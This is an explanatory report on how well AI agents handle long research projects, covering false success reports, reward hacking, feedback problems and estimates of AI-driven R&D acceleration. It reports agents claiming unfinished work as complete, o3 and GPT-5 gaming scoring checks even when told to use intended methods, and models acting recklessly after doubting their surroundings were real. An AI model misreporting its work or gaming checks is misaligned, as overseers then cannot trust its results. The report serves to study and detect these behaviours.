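An agent may also stop too early and report success. Chen and colleagues describe agents that report a half-finished repair as complete, a mistake they say a junior engineer wouldn't make. On a long project, a false report of success does more damage than an admitted failure because the next task builds on it.

Developers have reduced false reports by training models against them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, some of them with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. When it announced the model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had misrepresented its work on 47% of a set of coding tasks, and GPT-5 with reasoning on 17%. The rate in ordinary work should be much lower, because these tasks were chosen to provoke false reports, but 17% is still far too high for an agent that works for a week without reporting to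 anyone.

The other remedy is to rely less on the agent's own reports. For example, a harness can keep the task on the cluster open until it receives a measurement made after the repair.

### Reward hacking

When an agent can't finish a task, or has an easier way to score, it may pass the check without doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that o3 did this in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take a person about a day. On METR's larger set of mostly shorter software tasks, o3 did it in 0.7% of runs. The agents could also see how the scoring worked on RE-Bench, so task length alone may not explain the difference.

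The model didn't appear to have misunderstood the tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. On one task, it still cheated in most runs when told to use the intended method. One would expect this if training had rewarded high scores more consistently than it had rewarded following such instructions. MONA, the training method that doesn't credit earlier steps with later rewards, addresses hacks that an agent prepares over several steps.

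METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating, so the behaviour didn't end with o3. METR now searches each new model's runs for reward hacks using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. This takes work, and it depends on a readable transcript and on reviewers who know what an honest solution looks like. Hiding the scoring code and testing the result on fresh cases removes many opportunities to cheat, but it doesn't help when the agent has to build its own tests, as it often does on a long project.

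### Disregard of contrary evidence

An agent may keep working from a false assumption instead of questioning it, and this is the hardest failure to catch from outside. A LessWrong user in the discussion of tdko's post described giving coding models tasks that rested on a false assumption, such as a request to display information that doesn't exist until a later stage of the program. GPT-5 would work for a long time and alter the code until something looked like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped and asked. This is one person's impression, but the same user also pointed out that stopping to ask probably lowers a model's score on METR's tasks, since a benchmark gives no credit for a good question when nobody is there to answer it.

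Long runs can still go wrong with more capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in several security tests, Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

An agent can easily explain away contrary evidence one piece at a time. If it has concluded that the data are at fault, it can treat a clean data check as incomplete, then do the same with a second, and each explanation becomes part of the context for the next. A separate model that sees only the observations, and not the reasoning behind the current theory, is less likely to defend that theory. The harness could call this reviewer before any step that takes a lot of time or compute, and it could let the agent end its run by reporting that the task can't be done as described. Training must also give that ending some reward, or the agent will learn to avoid it.

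## Research projects lasting days or months

The agent diagnosing the problem on the training cluster would know within hours whether it was right, because a short training run after it repaired the random seed would show whether the scores recovered. In most research, a team may wait months to learn whether a line of work was worth starting, and it seldom learns what a different one would have produced.

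### Feedback at each stage

Suppose engineers have a cluster free for a month and give an agent five ideas for improving their next model. The agent has to choose one, and this choice gets the slowest feedback of any decision in the project. If the month produces no improvement, the idea may have been bad, or the agent may have tested a good idea badly. Nobody tries the other four ideas, so there are no other results to compare.

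Even with a clear score for every project, an agent would be slow to learn how to choose projects. If one way of choosing leads to a useful result 30% of the time and another 20%, a conventional statistical test needs about 300 projects chosen each way to detect the difference four times out of five. At a month per project, that is 25 years of work for each way of choosing. A developer can run projects in parallel, but each still uses a month of computing. An agent therefore needs what researchers call taste, the ability to judge ideas on indirect evidence, such as how similar ideas turned out and how much a success would be worth.

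An agent that designs and runs an experiment can make mistakes that produce no error message. A mistyped file name stops the job within seconds, but if the test model is too small to show the effect, the job runs normally and returns a number that looks valid. The agent therefore has to work out what it would conclude from each possible result before it launches the experiment.

The agent gets its results as soon as the job ends, but their meaning may be unclear. Suppose the split across two chips actually lowers scores by four points, and the scores of identical models vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between one run with the split and one without it then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so about 8% of such comparisons would show no harm from the split. Averaging four pairs of runs lowers this to about 0.2% but takes four times as much compute.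 The agent has to decide how much evidence is enough, given that the cluster could be running other jobs.

Feedback on a change of plan is slow for the same reason as feedback on the original choice. If the agent drops an idea that would have worked in another week, its records won't show the mistake. The agent also has to notice, without being asked, that a new measurement bears on the plan. In *SlowLab* (October 2026), three low-cost models did not use mid-season measurements to change what they planted. Stronger models may do better, but a laboratory would most likely choose cheap ones to run for a whole season.

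Readers can respond to an agent's report within days, but they see only what the agent included. If an agent tries 20 variants of a method that has no effect, the chance that at least one passes a test with a 5% false positive rate is 64%. A report on that variant alone would look convincing, and readers would have to repeat the work to discover that the method doesn't work. The agent therefore needs to record its failures and report them, although a reward for impressive results would encourage it to leave them out.

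### Work with results that others can check

Formal proof gives faster and clearer feedback than other kinds of research. Mathematicians *formalise* a proof by writing it in a language that lets a program verify every step. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with a long argument that draws on much of modern number theory. An AI system has now formalised a proof of the theorem in an eleven-day run.

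Eleven days is a long time for an agent to stay on task, but this project left out most of the decisions that make research hard. The question was settled in advance, and the agent had a human proof to follow. A proof checker accepts or rejects each lemma, so later work can't rest on an undetected mistake in an earlier proof. The theorem takes one line to state, so people can easily confirm that the program checked the right claim. The run is good evidence that an agent can carry out a very large, well-specified research task, but little evidence about how it would choose one.

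HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

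Nobody knew beforehand that such an attack existed, so the model had no finished argument to follow. But it had a definite target, and cryptographers can check a proposed attack much faster than they can find one. A person took part throughout, so it is hard to say how much the model would have achieved alone.

METR found the same pattern inside AI companies. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Its examples are rewriting existing software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. The agents were much weaker on problems that required strategic judgement or a model of what an opponent would do. Cotra adds that on some very well-specified jobs, such as writing a web browser or porting a large game, agents did better than their measured time horizons would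 suggest.

### Research inside AI companies

Few outsiders can observe ordinary research work, so most figures for it come from the companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March.

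The rate varied widely with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Differences in feedback may explain the gap. An agent that watches a training run gets new numbers every few minutes and usually has to recognise a known kind of trouble. Code that serves a model has to work with many other systems under heavy load, and some of its faults appear only under those conditions.

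An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work. Suppose a task takes the researcher three hours, while briefing the agent and checking its result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, as it did in October, and its failures are worthless, the researcher spends an average of 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours. That is just under two hours, a speed-up of about 1.5. At March's success rate, the speed-up would have been about 1.1. October's would also fall to about 1.1 if briefing and checking took an hour. The time spent on checking therefore matters about as much as the success rate, and checking takes longest when errors are hard to spot.

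METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly measured how much a newer model sped up research work. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

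Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey of researchers, who may misjudge how much AI helps them. But the study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task also had a measurable goal, making a script run faster, and nobody had to decide whether that was a good use of the day.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to estimate the effect on a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The underlying measurement uses Anthropic's version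 of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure would understate its progress.

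METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR is much less sure about the 80% figure, and it thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

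Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

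The estimate also concerns how fast scores rise, not how much of a research project an agent can do. Agents could double the pace by running experiments and fixing code while people still choose every question, and the index would look the same as if agents had begun to choose good questions themselves.

Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks based on the report that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted version. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

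If progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and each further step of that size doubles the pace again, the next steps take three months, then six weeks, and so on. The whole endless series would fit into one year. This holds only if every step speeds up the next by as much as the last one did. Work that can't be hurried, such as a training run that needs a month of chip time, would break the pattern.

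METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this consistent with what the companies had been saying, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He also notes that public models alone provide a weaker case for acceleration, because the companies' unreleased models are more advanced.

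### Tasks that call for judgement

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

These errors come early in a project and do more damage than a bug. An agent that optimises the wrong measure can carry out every later step correctly and still answer the wrong question. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

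Later evaluations include tasks aimed at this weakness. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 on one called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. METR also used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of reasoning about concepts.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes more tasks of this kind. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own work, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

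Accounts of the design task differ. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. These statements can all be right only if they refer to different standards. For instance, a design might earn a passing score but still not be one that METR would use. The change over the year is easier to interpret than the current level. Designs that experts would once have dismissed are now close to acceptable, though METR apparently still can't hand this work to a model.

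Similarly, when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work, none met the standard for its employees. In both cases, specialists judged work in their own field. Their standards are probably higher than those of an automatic test, but they also determine whether research gets used.

Judgements like these are expensive to collect and hard to compare across years, because the experts and their expectations change too. Newsroom America reports that METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

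### Whether benchmark horizons carry over to research

In METR's latest tests, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week. People disagree about what this implies for research, and figures from inside companies have intensified the disagreement.

Naam thinks models' horizons are far longer on benchmarks than at work. He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmarks, using each model's score on Epoch's index to estimate its METR horizon. For the same models, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By that calculation, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's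 on tasks of about nine.

Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to the job, whereas OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. If a newcomer takes three times as long as an insider, adjusting for this reduces a ratio of 33 to 11.

Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among critics' objections, may matter even more. If one workplace task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, this halves the agent's 80% horizon if the slope β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 0.5. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

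The opposite bias exists too. Researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect them to complete, which raises the success rate at work. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

OpenAI's other figures suggest a smaller gap. If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks that take around three hours and 80% on tasks that take 12 minutes, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A working week is still about 19 times as long, which supports Naam's warning against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of project an agent can take on at work.

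His claim that the gap is widening is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark forecasts would predict. But the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, which raised the odds of success by a factor of 2.9. This implies that the horizon doubles every 4.6 months if β is 1, or every 2.7 months if β is about 0.6, which fits OpenAI's two figures better. METR's trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, is between the two. OpenAI's agents may therefore be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, as Opus 4.5 did in METR's tests.

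Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He finds rapid progress in nearly every kind of task, including LMCA, which contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

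Naam's 33-fold ratio for OpenAI and the lag that Todd expects describe roughly the same gap, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 33-fold in about 18 months. Naam and Todd disagree about what happens next. If horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, agents will do at work in mid-2028 what they do on benchmarks now. If they grow half as fast, the same increase will take three years, and horizons on benchmarks will be much further ahead by then.

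Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the divide to persist. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations will do more than capabilities to determine how fast AI changes the world. In a laboratory, that could mean that agents produce results faster than people can decide which ones to trust. The improvement on METR's design task is some evidence that the chasm isn't growing everywhere, but it is only one task, scored by one organisation.

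Todd also disputes the claim that reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be checked quickly. He thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual methods still work on slow tasks but take longer. This seems right for experiments that take a day, since a developer can run thousands in parallel and wait. But a model learning to choose research questions could need hundreds of month-long projects to learn one modest lesson, unless skills learned on quicker tasks carry over. Todd thinks these skills do carry over, at least in part.

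He adds that more efficient learning algorithms would reduce the amount of experience required, and that finding them is probably a verifiable task. If a short training run can show that an algorithm learns from fewer examples, agents can search for better ones under the conditions where they already work best. But the search will be as slow as the research it is meant to speed up if the advantage appears only over projects that last for months.
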